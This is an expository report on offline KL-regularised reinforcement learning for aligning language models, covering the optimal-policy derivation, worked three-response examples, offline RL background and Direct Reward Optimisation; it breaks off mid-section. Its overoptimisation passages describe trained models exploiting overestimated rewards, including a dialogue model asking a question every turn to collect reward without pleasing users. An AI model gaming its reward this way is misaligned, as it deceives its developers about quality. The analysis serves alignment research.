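# Offline regularised reinforcement learning for aligning language models, and the role of the divergence penalty

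## The penalised objective and its exact solution

A language model that has only learned to continue text gives both good and bad answers, so its developers usually train it further to give the kind people want, which researchers call alignment. Offline regularised reinforcement learning is a family of alignment methods that use a fixed set of responses people have already rated, so the model doesn't generate new ones for rating during training. Training raises the probability of the well-rated responses and penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started as.

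When the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as it usually is, the model that maximises the penalised objective has an exact formula. Several of the field's best-known training losses come from rearranging that formula.

### Policies, ratings and comparisons

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. Much of the theory ignores these steps. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) treat the prompt as a context and the complete response as one action, which reinforcement learning researchers call a contextual bandit. The language model is then a policy π, a rule that gives a probability distribution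 over complete responses for each prompt. The reward r(x,y) is a single number that measures how good the response is.

Human feedback on responses comes in two forms. A rater may compare two responses to the same prompt, which gives a record of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Or someone may rate a single response. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, represent a single rating as a prompt, a response and a number r, with r = 1 for a thumbs-up. They argue that single ratings are more plentiful, since paid raters generally do the comparing while ordinary users can click a thumbs-up at a much larger scale.

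A comparison contains no number, so a method that learns from comparisons needs some assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from pairwise contests. The same model underlies chess ratings. It gives the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

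where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give an even chance. A response that is better by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 wins about 95%. Given a set of comparisons, one can fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable.

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no choice probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward. The model also puts all responses to a prompt on one scale, which rules out circular preferences (A usually beats B, B usually beats C, C usually beats A), though real groups of raters may well have them. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes one later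 method, IPO, as an attempt to do without the Bradley-Terry assumption. The assumption remains the common starting point, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) still presents it that way.

How a method uses its data matters as much as the form of the feedback. In online training, the current model generates responses, a reward model or a person scores them, and the model is updated and generates new responses. In offline training, the responses are fixed before training begins. The behaviour policy, μ, is whatever produced them, such as an earlier version of the same model, a mixture of several models, or people. Huang and colleagues assume in their analysis that the reference model produced both responses in every pair, so μ is the reference model. Richemond and colleagues leave μ unknown, which is closer to the situation of a developer working from user logs.

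Online training avoids some problems that later sections describe, but it takes a lot of computation. Richemond and colleagues note that the developer must either keep generating responses or reuse old ones with a correction called importance sampling. This correction weights each old response by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it than the model that generated it. The weights can vary enormously between responses, which makes the resulting estimates very noisy.

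### What the objective rewards and what it charges for

The reference policy, π_ref, is the model from which training penalises divergence. Usually it is a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, meaning training to imitate good example responses. For any response, the log-ratio

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

measures how far training has moved that response's log-probability. It is positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio over the responses that the policy itself would give:

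KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The usual training penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because it averages over the policy's own responses, it grows large when the policy often gives responses that the reference almost never gives. A response that the policy has dropped altogether contributes nothing to the sum, but its probability has moved to other responses, and the effect appears in their terms. The divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two distributions gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), which becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response that the reference could produce.

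The objective is then to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts x and over responses y drawn from π, and the KL term is likewise an average over prompts. The number β > 0 is the penalty strength. One can read it as a price: each unit of divergence has to bring in at least β units of extra reward to be worth having.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted on, so its scores are unreliable for a policy that produces very different text. The penalty also preserves variety, whereas an unpenalised policy might give the same high-scoring answer every time. The second reason would hold even if the reward were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed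 as Bayesian inference*, point out that plain reward maximisation puts all the probability on the best response, and developers often want a model that can produce more than one. They trace the penalised objective to work by Jaques and colleagues in 2017 and 2019, who called it KL-control.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) expresses −KL(π‖π_ref) as the entropy of π (a measure of how spread out it is) plus the average of log π_ref over the policy's responses. The penalty therefore encourages the policy to vary its responses and to choose ones that are likely under π_ref.

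### Deriving the best policy

The derivation needs only a rearrangement and one fact about KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give it in full in an appendix, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a compact version. Suppose first that the policy can be any probability distribution. It can then have a separate distribution for each prompt, so it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt x.

Write the objective for that prompt as a single sum:

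J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x,y) − β log (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ].

The reward is the same thing as β · log exp(r(x,y)/β). Moving it inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log { π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)] }.

This is nearly a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the quantities in the square brackets do not sum to one over all responses, so they are not a probability distribution. Their sum is

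Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β),

which is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference. Dividing by Z(x) turns them into a proper distribution; call it π*. Putting it into the objective leaves a term in log Z(x) over:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π* (Gibbs' inequality). So π* is the unique best policy. With the name V*(x) for β log Z(x), the solution reads

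π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / exp(V*(x)/β),

V*(x) = β · log E[exp(r(x,y)/β)], with y drawn from π_ref.

V*(x) is both the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one and the highest value the objective can reach on that prompt. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives the same quantity as the optimal value function, the reinforcement learning term for the best total attainable from a given situation. The last expression for J also shows that any other policy π falls short of this maximum by exactly β · KL(π‖π*).

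The best policy, π*, is the reference distribution with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescaled to sum to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. In their example, r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is the probability that the text is inoffensive, and π* is the reference distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

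Multiplication also means that if π_ref(y|x) is zero, π*(y|x) is zero too, whatever the reward. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, and if π_ref gives every response some probability, so does π*. But a response with a very small reference probability needs a large reward advantage, relative to β, to become likely. For example, if a response has reference probability 10⁻²⁰ and all other responses have equal reward, its reward must be about 46β higher than theirs before π* gives it as much probability as all of them together.

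### The equation behind the losses

The formula is exact, but nobody can compute π* from it in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁶⁹ responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues say the formula is hard to use directly because estimating Z(x) takes so much computation.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives something more useful:

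r(x,y) − V*(x) = β · log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The left side is how much a response's reward exceeds the prompt's value. The right side is β times the log-ratio, which requires evaluating two known models on one known response, with no sum over alternatives. The equation holds separately for each response, so a recorded response and its rating are enough to check whether a given policy satisfies it there. The losses in later sections enforce this equation on data. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) squares the difference between the two sides and learns V alongside the policy, while Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) subtracts the equation for one response from the equation for another, so that V*(x) cancels.

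We can read the equation from right to left to score responses using any trained policy. The score is β times the policy's log-ratio and is called the implicit reward. It is the reward for which that policy would be optimal, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a per-prompt constant to the reward changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy, because V*(x) rises by the same amount. Comparison data therefore can't determine the level of reward, but the optimal policy doesn't depend on it. A loss for single ratings has to account for V*(x) somehow, because its data contain actual reward levels.

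The equation is also used outside offline training. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) call r − V* the optimal advantage and train reasoning models by regressing the log-ratio on it. They use the model that generated the samples as the reference, updating it from time to time, and apply no penalty for moving away from the original fine-tuned model.

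Although the sum in V*(x) is very large, one can estimate V*(x) by sampling, because it is a function of an average over the reference's responses. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does this in its first stage. It draws N responses to each prompt from the reference, averages exp(r/β), takes the logarithm and multiplies by β. This requires a way to score the new responses, such as an automatic check of a mathematical answer, so a developer who has only one rated response per prompt cannot do it.

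### A worked example

One small example recurs in the rest of this report. A single prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the reference model produces with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so B is the good response. Let β = 1.

The reward factors are exp(0) = 1 for A and C and exp(1) ≈ 2.718 for B. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.6, 0.815 and 0.1 for A, B and C, which sum to Z ≈ 1.515. So V* = log Z ≈ 0.416, and dividing the products by Z gives π* ≈ (0.396, 0.538, 0.066). Expected reward rises from 0.30 to 0.54, with KL(π*‖π_ref) ≈ 0.12.

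The reward equation holds for each response. For B the log-ratio is log(0.538/0.3) ≈ 0.584, which is 1 − 0.416. For A and C it is about −0.416, which is 0 − 0.416. Because A and C have the same reward, their probabilities shrink by the same factor, and A remains six times as likely as C, as it was under the reference.

The best policy gives the good response, B, barely more than half the time because moving further from the reference would add more penalty than reward. Always answering B would earn the full reward of 1, but its divergence from the reference is log(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20, so at β = 1 the objective is −0.20. Staying at the reference scores 0.30, while the optimum scores 0.54 − 0.12 ≈ 0.42, which matches V*. Rewards of 5, 6 and 5 would give the same policy but raise V* to 5.416. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model would choose B over A about 73% of the time under either set of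 rewards.

### Very large and very small β

Changing β in the example, with everything else fixed, gives these optimal policies:

| β | π* for A, B, C | Expected reward | KL from reference | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit (β → ∞) | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.582, 0.321, 0.097 | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.396, 0.538, 0.066 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.416 |
| 0.5 | 0.206, 0.760, 0.034 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.535 |
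| 0.1 | 0.0001, 0.9999, 0.00002 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.880 |
| β → 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.20 | 1 |

When β is very large, r/β is close to zero, so all the reward factors are close to 1 and π* is close to the reference. V* is then close to the reference's average reward, here 0.30. When β is very small, the factor for the best response is far larger than the others, so π* puts nearly all its probability on B and V* approaches the highest available reward. If two responses tied for best, π* would in the limit split the probability between them in proportion to their reference probabilities. *BASIS* (2026) uses this range of policies as a rough picture of training, which begins at the reference and ends near the reward-maximising policy. It estimates the expected reward at each β using only reference samples, each weighted by exp(r/β).

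Such estimates are unreliable when β is small. Ritter and colleagues note that as β goes to zero, the sampled estimate of V* becomes the highest reward in the sample. For a right-or-wrong reward, they add, it converges to the true value only if the sampling model has some chance of being right. In the example, the probability that five draws from the reference all miss B is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. When they do, the estimate of V* is 0 at every β, and the sample contains no evidence that a better response exists.

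The derivation let π be any distribution, but a language model can represent only the distributions its parameters can produce, and π* may not be one of them. Since the objective equals V*(x) − β · KL(π‖π*), maximising it still means finding the representable policy closest to π* in reverse KL, but that policy may not be much like π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the consequences for rewards of 0 or 1. For any two representable policies, the objective weights the difference in their success rates 1/β times as heavily as the difference in their divergence from the reference. The paper therefore predicts, qualitatively, that at small β a narrow policy that nearly always succeeds with a few responses will score higher than a varied one that succeeds slightly less often, even where π* itself is varied.

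Something similar may explain a measurement in *ARMOR* (2026), which tracked the KL divergence in both directions during online training. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL, which shows whether the model still covers what the reference would produce, fell much more slowly. For the exact solution in the three-response example, the forward KL instead falls faster than the reverse KL, from 5.80 at β = 0.1 to 0.12 at β = 1. *ARMOR* attributes its result to the tendency of reverse KL to settle on a few modes. That tendency matters most when the model cannot reach π* or the optimiser stops short of it.

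## What goes wrong on fixed data without a penalty

The worked example used the true rewards. A developer with a fixed set of rated responses can only estimate rewards, and the estimates are least reliable for responses unlike the recorded ones. Training makes the problem worse because it is meant to change the model's answers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), calls this problem distribution shift, meaning that a learned function has to handle inputs from a different distribution than the one it was fitted on.

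If the penalty is weak, errors in the estimated reward can dominate the result. Training can also fail even when every rating is correct, because a loss that works well online may have no minimum on fixed data.

### Overestimated rewards

Take the prompt with responses A, B and C again, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and true rewards 0, 1 and 0. Suppose the data contain many ratings of A and B but none of C, and that a reward model fitted to them is right about A and B but gives C a reward of 2. Nothing in the data contradicts that number. The formula for the best policy then gives these results:

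| β | π for A, B, C | Estimated reward | True reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit (β → ∞) | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.538, 0.328, 0.134 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.279, 0.379, 0.343 | 1.06 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.072, 0.268, 0.660 | 1.59 | 0.27 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000001, 0.0001, 0.9999 | 2.00 | 0.0001 | 2.30 |

As β falls, the estimated reward keeps rising towards 2. The true reward, which is the probability of B, peaks at 0.38 when β is about 1.1. It falls back to the reference's 0.30 when β is about 0.56, and at smaller values of β the trained model is worse than the reference. At β = 0.1, the true reward was 1.00 with correct rewards, but one wrong estimate, for a response the reference gives only a tenth of the time, reduces it to almost 0.

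The true reward rises at first because A starts with most of the probability. Lowering β moves probability from A to both B and C, and the share that goes to B raises the true reward. Once A has little probability left, C's gains come mainly from B.

The reward model doesn't have to be biased upwards for this to happen. If it had given C a reward of −2, the model would almost never have produced C, and the true reward at β = 1 would have been 0.57. Underestimating a good response means missing an improvement, but it doesn't make the model favour a bad one. A real prompt has a vast number of unrecorded responses, some of which will have estimates that are too high by chance, and optimisation raises the probability of those responses. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) makes the same point about estimated values, where errors can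 fall in either direction but choosing the maximum turns them into persistent overestimation.

This pattern of rising scores and falling quality is called overoptimisation, and a later section gives measurements of it in language models. Huang and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary overfitting because the missing information is about what would happen if the model gave responses outside the data. More data of the same kind may not supply that information. If the behaviour policy never produces C, a million more records will contain no rating of C. Fixed data also limit what training can find, since a good response that appears nowhere in the data may be impossible to discover. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this limit but set it aside because no training method can remove it.

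In online training, the model's own responses reveal the mistake. At β = 1, the policy in the table gives C about a third of the time, so ten samples would include at least one C with a probability of more than 98%. A rater would score it 0, and the developer could refit the reward model. If the same frozen reward model scored the new responses instead, it would give C a 2 every time, and the mistake would remain. Huang and colleagues therefore attribute the benefit of online methods to new feedback from people or AI systems, which corrects the reward model during training.

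Long responses add another difficulty if we treat each token as a separate decision. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result about imitation. Suppose a model trained on correct examples makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as the text so far resembles its training data. One mistake can lead to unfamiliar text, where that error rate no longer holds and more mistakes follow. The expected number of mistakes over H steps can therefore grow in proportion to H²ε. If the developer can also collect correct labels for the text the model itself produces, the number grows only in proportion to Hε. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, H²ε is 10 and Hε is 0.1.

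### A loss with no minimum

Now suppose that every recorded rating is correct. A natural way to use the ratings, borrowed from online reinforcement learning, is to maximise the average of

(r(x,y) − b) · log π(y|x)

over the recorded responses, where b is a baseline such as the average rating. Responses rated above b become more likely and responses rated below b become less likely, which sounds like what we want.

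A recorded response with r − b = −1 contributes −log π(y|x) to the objective, so each tenfold cut in its probability adds log 10 ≈ 2.3, whether the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01 or from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²¹. The objective therefore has no maximum, and further training keeps pushing the response's probability towards zero. The size of the shortfall from the baseline affects only the speed, so training also pushes a decent response rated 0.69 towards probability zero if the baseline is 0.70.

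The same formula is far less dangerous online, because the responses come from the current model. A response with probability p makes up a fraction p of the samples, so the model trains on it less often as it becomes rare. If the model assigns each response a score and converts the scores to probabilities, the average push on this response's score is proportional to p(1 − p), which shrinks to zero with p. In a fixed data set, the response appears equally often whatever its current probability, so the push is proportional to 1 − p, which approaches its maximum as p falls.

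The choice of baseline also matters more offline. When the samples come from the current policy, the gradient of log π averages to zero, so subtracting a baseline reduces noise without changing the expected update. Richemond and colleagues point out that this cancellation fails for responses from another policy. With fixed data, the baseline determines which responses training makes less likely. If ratings are 0 or 1, setting b = 0 ensures that r − b is never negative and the objective can't exceed zero. However, training then only imitates the responses with a thumbs-up, and those with a thumbs-down have no effect.

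A squared penalty on the log-ratio solves the problem. Write ℓ for the log-ratio. Since π_ref is fixed, maximising (r − b) · log π is the same as maximising (r − b) · ℓ. Subtracting (β/2) · ℓ² gives

(r − b) · ℓ − (β/2) · ℓ².

Its derivative with respect to ℓ is (r − b) − βℓ, which is zero at

ℓ = (r − b)/β.

For the response with r − b = −1 at β = 1, the best log-ratio is −1, so the response keeps exp(−1), or 37%, of its reference probability. At β = 5 it keeps 82%, and at β = 0.1 it keeps 0.005%. The response rated 0.01 below the baseline keeps 99% at β = 1. The size of the shortfall now determines how far the probability falls. This calculation treats each response separately, but probabilities must sum to one, so a model may not reach the best log-ratio for every response at once.

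The condition ℓ = (r − b)/β is the reward equation from the previous section with b in place of V*(x). Expanding ½(r − b − βℓ)² gives −β times the penalised expression above, plus a constant, so minimising this squared error is the same as maximising a policy-gradient term with a squared penalty. Richemond and colleagues find these two terms in the gradient of their DRO loss, where a learned V(x) replaces b.

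KL is the log-ratio averaged over the policy's own responses. Averaging it over the recorded responses instead would give (r − b)ℓ − βℓ = (r − b − β)ℓ, which only raises the baseline by β. The objective would still have no maximum, and training would push the probabilities of even more responses towards zero.

### Reweighting old responses

Importance sampling is another way to avoid this problem. It weights each recorded response by π(y|x)/μ(y|x), which on average reproduces the online update. When a response becomes rare under the current model, its weight falls, so it affects the update less, as it would online.

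The weight of a whole response is a product of one ratio per token, and Levine and colleagues note that this makes the variance grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose that at each token the current model's probability is either 20% higher or 20% lower than the behaviour policy's, with equal chances and independently of the other tokens. The weights still average 1, but their average square is 1.04 to the power of the length. By the usual rule of thumb for effective sample size, it takes about 50 recorded responses of 100 tokens to give as much information as one fresh response from the current model. At 500 tokens, it takes about 330 million. A typical 500-token response gets a weight of around 0.00004, and a few extremely rare responses have weights large enough to bring the average up to 1.

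A developer can reduce the noise by clipping large weights or dividing all of them by their sum, but this introduces some bias. Another refinement multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to the step where it arrives, but this doesn't help when a single rating comes at the end of the response. Levine and colleagues judge that these estimators often remain too noisy in practice. Computing the weights also requires μ(y|x), which may be unknown.

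Even perfect weights would not fix the problem with C in the example above because, as Fujimoto and colleagues observe, reweighting the data can't help with actions that the data lack. Importance sampling works best when the current policy stays close to the behaviour policy, and some methods add a penalty to stop the weights from growing too large.

### Staying near the data in offline reinforcement learning

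Researchers working on simulated robots encountered the overestimation problem before it became a concern for language models. Fujimoto and colleagues studied Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using a standard algorithm called DDPG. DDPG estimates each action's value, meaning the total future reward that would follow from it, and trains a policy to choose actions with high values. In one experiment, two agents learned at the same time from the same records, but only one of them chose the recorded actions. That agent did much better in every trial. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps of an expert agent's good behaviour. It soon began to take actions the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their values, and it failed to learn the task.

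Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) addresses this problem by restricting which actions the algorithm can choose. One network, fitted to the data, proposes actions similar to the recorded ones. A second network adjusts these slightly, and the algorithm chooses the adjusted action with the highest estimated value.

In robot control, the algorithm learns the value of one action partly from its own estimate of the next action's value, so an overestimate can spread backwards and grow. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in which performance first improved and then fell sharply as training continued. More data generally didn't prevent the fall. Language models usually avoid this source of error because the whole response is treated as a single action with its own rating, so there is no next value to copy an error from. The robot results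 show the danger of unfamiliar actions, but they probably overstate how fast errors would build up in the single-action setting.

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) tested penalties on divergence from the behaviour policy using four simulated robots. Each dataset contained a million steps recorded from a partly trained policy, with the amount of added noise varying between datasets. Without a penalty, soft actor-critic (SAC), a common online algorithm, worked on HalfCheetah but failed on the other three robots. Yet the tutorial shows SAC collapsing on HalfCheetah, so whether an unpenalised method fails can depend on the data and settings as well as the task. Plain imitation never beat the partly trained policy, but adding a KL penalty to the value estimates did, and it also clearly outperformed BCQ.

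The type of penalty made surprisingly little difference. Wu and colleagues compared KL, estimated in two ways, with two other measures of the distance between distributions, and found no consistent winner. The learning rate and penalty strength mattered more. For each method and robot, the team tried six learning rates and five penalty strengths, and chose the best by running the trained policies in the simulator. That isn't possible with only recorded data, and the learned values were a poor guide to which settings worked. The results therefore show what a well-chosen penalty can achieve, but they don't provide a way to choose one offline.

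Levine and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can restrict a policy in the wrong way. If the behaviour policy chose actions uniformly at random, the data would cover every action and the learner could safely settle on the best one, but the penalty would still force it to spread its choices. This also happens in the three-response example, where the best policy under the penalty gives B only 54% of the time with correct rewards and β = 1, however many ratings of B there are. Levine and colleagues favour limiting the policy to actions that are reasonably common in the data and letting it choose freely among them. Wu and colleagues briefly tried penalties designed to do this and saw no clear benefit on their robots. But they expected the distinction might matter in contextual bandits, and much of the theory treats language models as contextual bandits.

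Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the policy unconstrained and lowered the value estimates instead. Their training loss, CQL, pushes down the values of actions the current policy favours and pushes up those of recorded actions. In a problem with a single step, minimising the loss reduces the estimated value of a response by

α · (π(y|x)/μ(y|x) − 1),

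where α is the weight on the extra term. A response that is three times as likely under the policy as in the data loses 2α. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the policy's average estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. Valuing a policy cautiously where data are thin is what researchers call pessimism. The proof assumes that every action has some probability in the data, though, so it doesn't settle the case of a response nobody recorded. In their experiments, they say, CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods.

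### An early test on recorded conversations

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied a KL penalty to offline training of dialogue models. The models were recurrent networks, which predate the transformers used in today's chatbots, and they chose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000. The researchers put more than 40 dialogue models online and recorded 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a model's reply. They then trained new models on this fixed set.

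Most of the rewards were based on users' reactions, including positive sentiment, longer conversations and laughter (measured by counting each "ha"). The model was also rewarded for asking questions. The training objective was the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from a pretrained model. Multiplying through by c gives the penalised objective of the previous section, with c as β. The records came from many different models, so the behaviour policy differed from the reference.

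Ninety paid raters chatted with the models and gave 718 sets of ratings. Each set covered quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales, for a maximum total of 35. The three versions with a KL penalty averaged between 14.0 and 14.7. Two versions of Q-learning without the penalty averaged 11.1 and 11.9, and an adaptation of BCQ to word choice averaged 10.6. The margins of error on the individual averages were 1.5 to 2 points, but the difference between the penalised models as a group and the others as a group was statistically significant.

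Without the penalty, the model moved steadily away from the pretrained one. It learned to ask a question in every turn and to fill every reply to the 30-token limit, often with phrases that made no sense. The penalised models still wrote plausible English but became more cheerful and polite. Overestimated values may not be the only cause. The reward for asking questions depended only on the model's own words, so a model could earn it without pleasing the user. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a badly chosen reward from the effect of value errors outside the data.

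BCQ's low score is also weak evidence against constraints of its kind. Jaques and colleagues had to leave out the step that adjusts proposed actions, which they thought might be essential. Soon afterwards, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported that, on several Atari games, a different version for discrete actions outperformed all the earlier algorithms tested.

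In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues report that the penalised models drew more positive reactions from users than the pretrained model did, which the rewards were meant to encourage, but their quality ratings were no higher. The researchers think their rewards left out much of what makes a good conversation. A model trained with the same penalty on users' upvotes and downvotes alone scored 13.0 in total, compared with 15.4 for one trained on the sentiment of users' replies. The researchers attributed the lower score to a shortage of votes, since users found voting a chore and rarely did it.

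## Learning from single rated responses: Direct Reward Optimisation

A squared penalty on the log-ratio ensures that the training objective on fixed ratings has a minimum, but the calculation above did not specify the baseline b. The right baseline is the prompt's value V*(x). In Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), Richemond and colleagues fit this value along with the policy.

### The loss and its minimum

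The data are triplets of a prompt x, a response y and a rating r, and the responses come from the behaviour policy μ. With ℓ again standing for the log-ratio, the loss is

L(π, V) = ½ · E[(r(x,y) − V(x) − β · ℓ(x,y))²],

where the average runs over prompts and over responses from μ. The squared quantity is the gap between the two sides of the reward equation. The probabilities μ(y|x) don't appear in it, so a developer can use responses of unknown origin.

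Richemond and colleagues prove that (π*, V*) is the only minimum if μ can produce exactly the responses that π_ref can. The proof has four steps:

1. The reward equation holds for π* and V* at every response, so their loss is zero, and an average of squares can't be lower than that.
2. Any other pair (π, V) with zero loss must satisfy the equation at every response μ can produce, which means every response π_ref can produce.
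3. Solving the equation for the policy gives π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / exp(V(x)/β).
4. These probabilities must sum to one. That forces V(x) to equal V*(x), and then π equals π*.

A formula connects V* and π*, but training doesn't have to enforce it. Training can adjust π and V separately, and they will satisfy the formula when the loss is at its minimum. Users' ratings of a response don't have to be consistent. If 70% of users would give it a thumbs-up, its average rating is 0.7, and the variation around that average adds a fixed amount to the loss that doesn't depend on π or V.

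The last step depends on the condition on μ. In the three-response example with β = 1, if the data contain correct ratings of A and B but none of C, then V = 1 gives zero loss, with probabilities of 0.22, 0.30 and 0.48 for A, B and C. Every other V above about 0.35 also gives zero loss, with the remaining probability going to C.

### Training two networks

The practical version, DRO-V, uses one network for the policy and another for the value. At each step it takes a batch of triplets and computes the error for each one:

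δ = r − V(x) − βℓ.

The value network's update is δ · ∇V(x), so V(x) rises when the rating is higher than V and the policy together account for. The policy's update is βδ · ∇log π(y|x). Richemond and colleagues divide it by β, which worked better in their experiments, and this leaves

(r − V(x)) · ∇log π(y|x) − (β/2) · ∇ℓ².

These are the policy-gradient term and the squared penalty from the previous section, with V(x) as the baseline. The pseudocode for DRO-V multiplies the second term by ½ instead of the derived β/2. The two factors are equal at β = 1, the default in the experiments. At β = 5, using ½ would push the policy towards ℓ = r − V, while the value network's update would still be based on 5ℓ = r − V, so an implementation should use β/2.

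For a given policy π, the best value, V^π(x), is the average of r − βℓ over the responses from μ. At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so V^π(x) is the average rating. In the three-response example, with data from the reference, it starts at 0.30 and reaches 0.416 when the policy reaches π*.

### When the value is wrong

Because a baseline doesn't average out on fixed data as it does online, a wrong V changes the policy that training ends with. Suppose V stays fixed at some wrong function and the policy trains until the loss stops falling. Richemond and colleagues show that the result, π_V, satisfies

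β · ℓ(x,y) = r(x,y) − V(x) − [π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x)] · [V^π(x) − V(x)],

with V^π computed for π_V itself. The last term is there because probabilities must sum to one. If V is too low, the targets r − V are too high for the policy to reach all of them at once, and the last term brings the log-ratios down. It has the largest effect on responses that are much more likely under the policy than in the data.

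From this they derive a limit on the damage:

|log(π_V(y|x)/π*(y|x))| ≤ (2/β) · max |(V^π(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|,

where the maximum is over responses. An error in V can therefore do the most harm when β is small or when the policy has moved far from the data.

In the three-response example, the correct V of 0.416 gives the good response, B, a probability of 0.54. Fixing V at 0 lowers this to 0.47, and fixing it at 1 raises it to 0.70. These errors change how far the policy moves from the reference, producing the same policies as a correct V would at β = 1.4 and β = 0.59 respectively, but neither makes the policy favour a bad response. The bound is loose here. With V at 0, it allows each probability to be wrong by a factor of about 1.5, while the actual errors are factors of about 1.15.

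### One response per prompt

Now suppose that each prompt appears only once, with one response and one rating, as it might in a log of user feedback. If V can take any value at each prompt, it can equal the recorded rating every time. If the policy also stays at the reference, every log-ratio is zero, so every error is zero and the loss is at its minimum even though the policy hasn't learned anything.

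Any policy, not just the reference, has zero loss if V(x) = r − βℓ at each recorded prompt, so the loss doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones. The theorem still holds because it concerns the average over all the responses μ could give to a prompt, which a single response doesn't determine.

DRO-V can learn from such data only because its value network can't set each prompt's value independently. The network takes only the prompt as input, not the response, and it tends to give similar prompts similar values. Suppose the data contain 100 similar requests for help with a spreadsheet formula, and 60 of the responses got a thumbs-up. A network that gives all of these prompts the same value will start near V = 0.6. At β = 1, the policy's targets are then log-ratios of 0.4 for the responses users liked and −0.6 for the others. If the liked responses have something in common, such as a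 worked example, the policy can learn to produce it more often.

If the value network trains long enough to memorise which of the 100 prompts had a satisfied user, the targets shrink to zero. But a network that is too rigid can't distinguish prompts where users rate generously from prompts where they rate harshly. DRO-V needs a value network between these extremes, and neither the theorem nor the error bound gives a way to find one.

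Two rated responses to the same prompt remove the difficulty. If one is rated 1 and the other 0, V cannot equal both ratings, and both errors are zero only when the policy's log-ratio for the first response exceeds its log-ratio for the second by 1/β.

### Replacing the value network with a batch average

Richemond and colleagues also describe a version with no value network, DRO-P. Substituting the best value V^π(x) into the loss leaves a loss for the policy alone:

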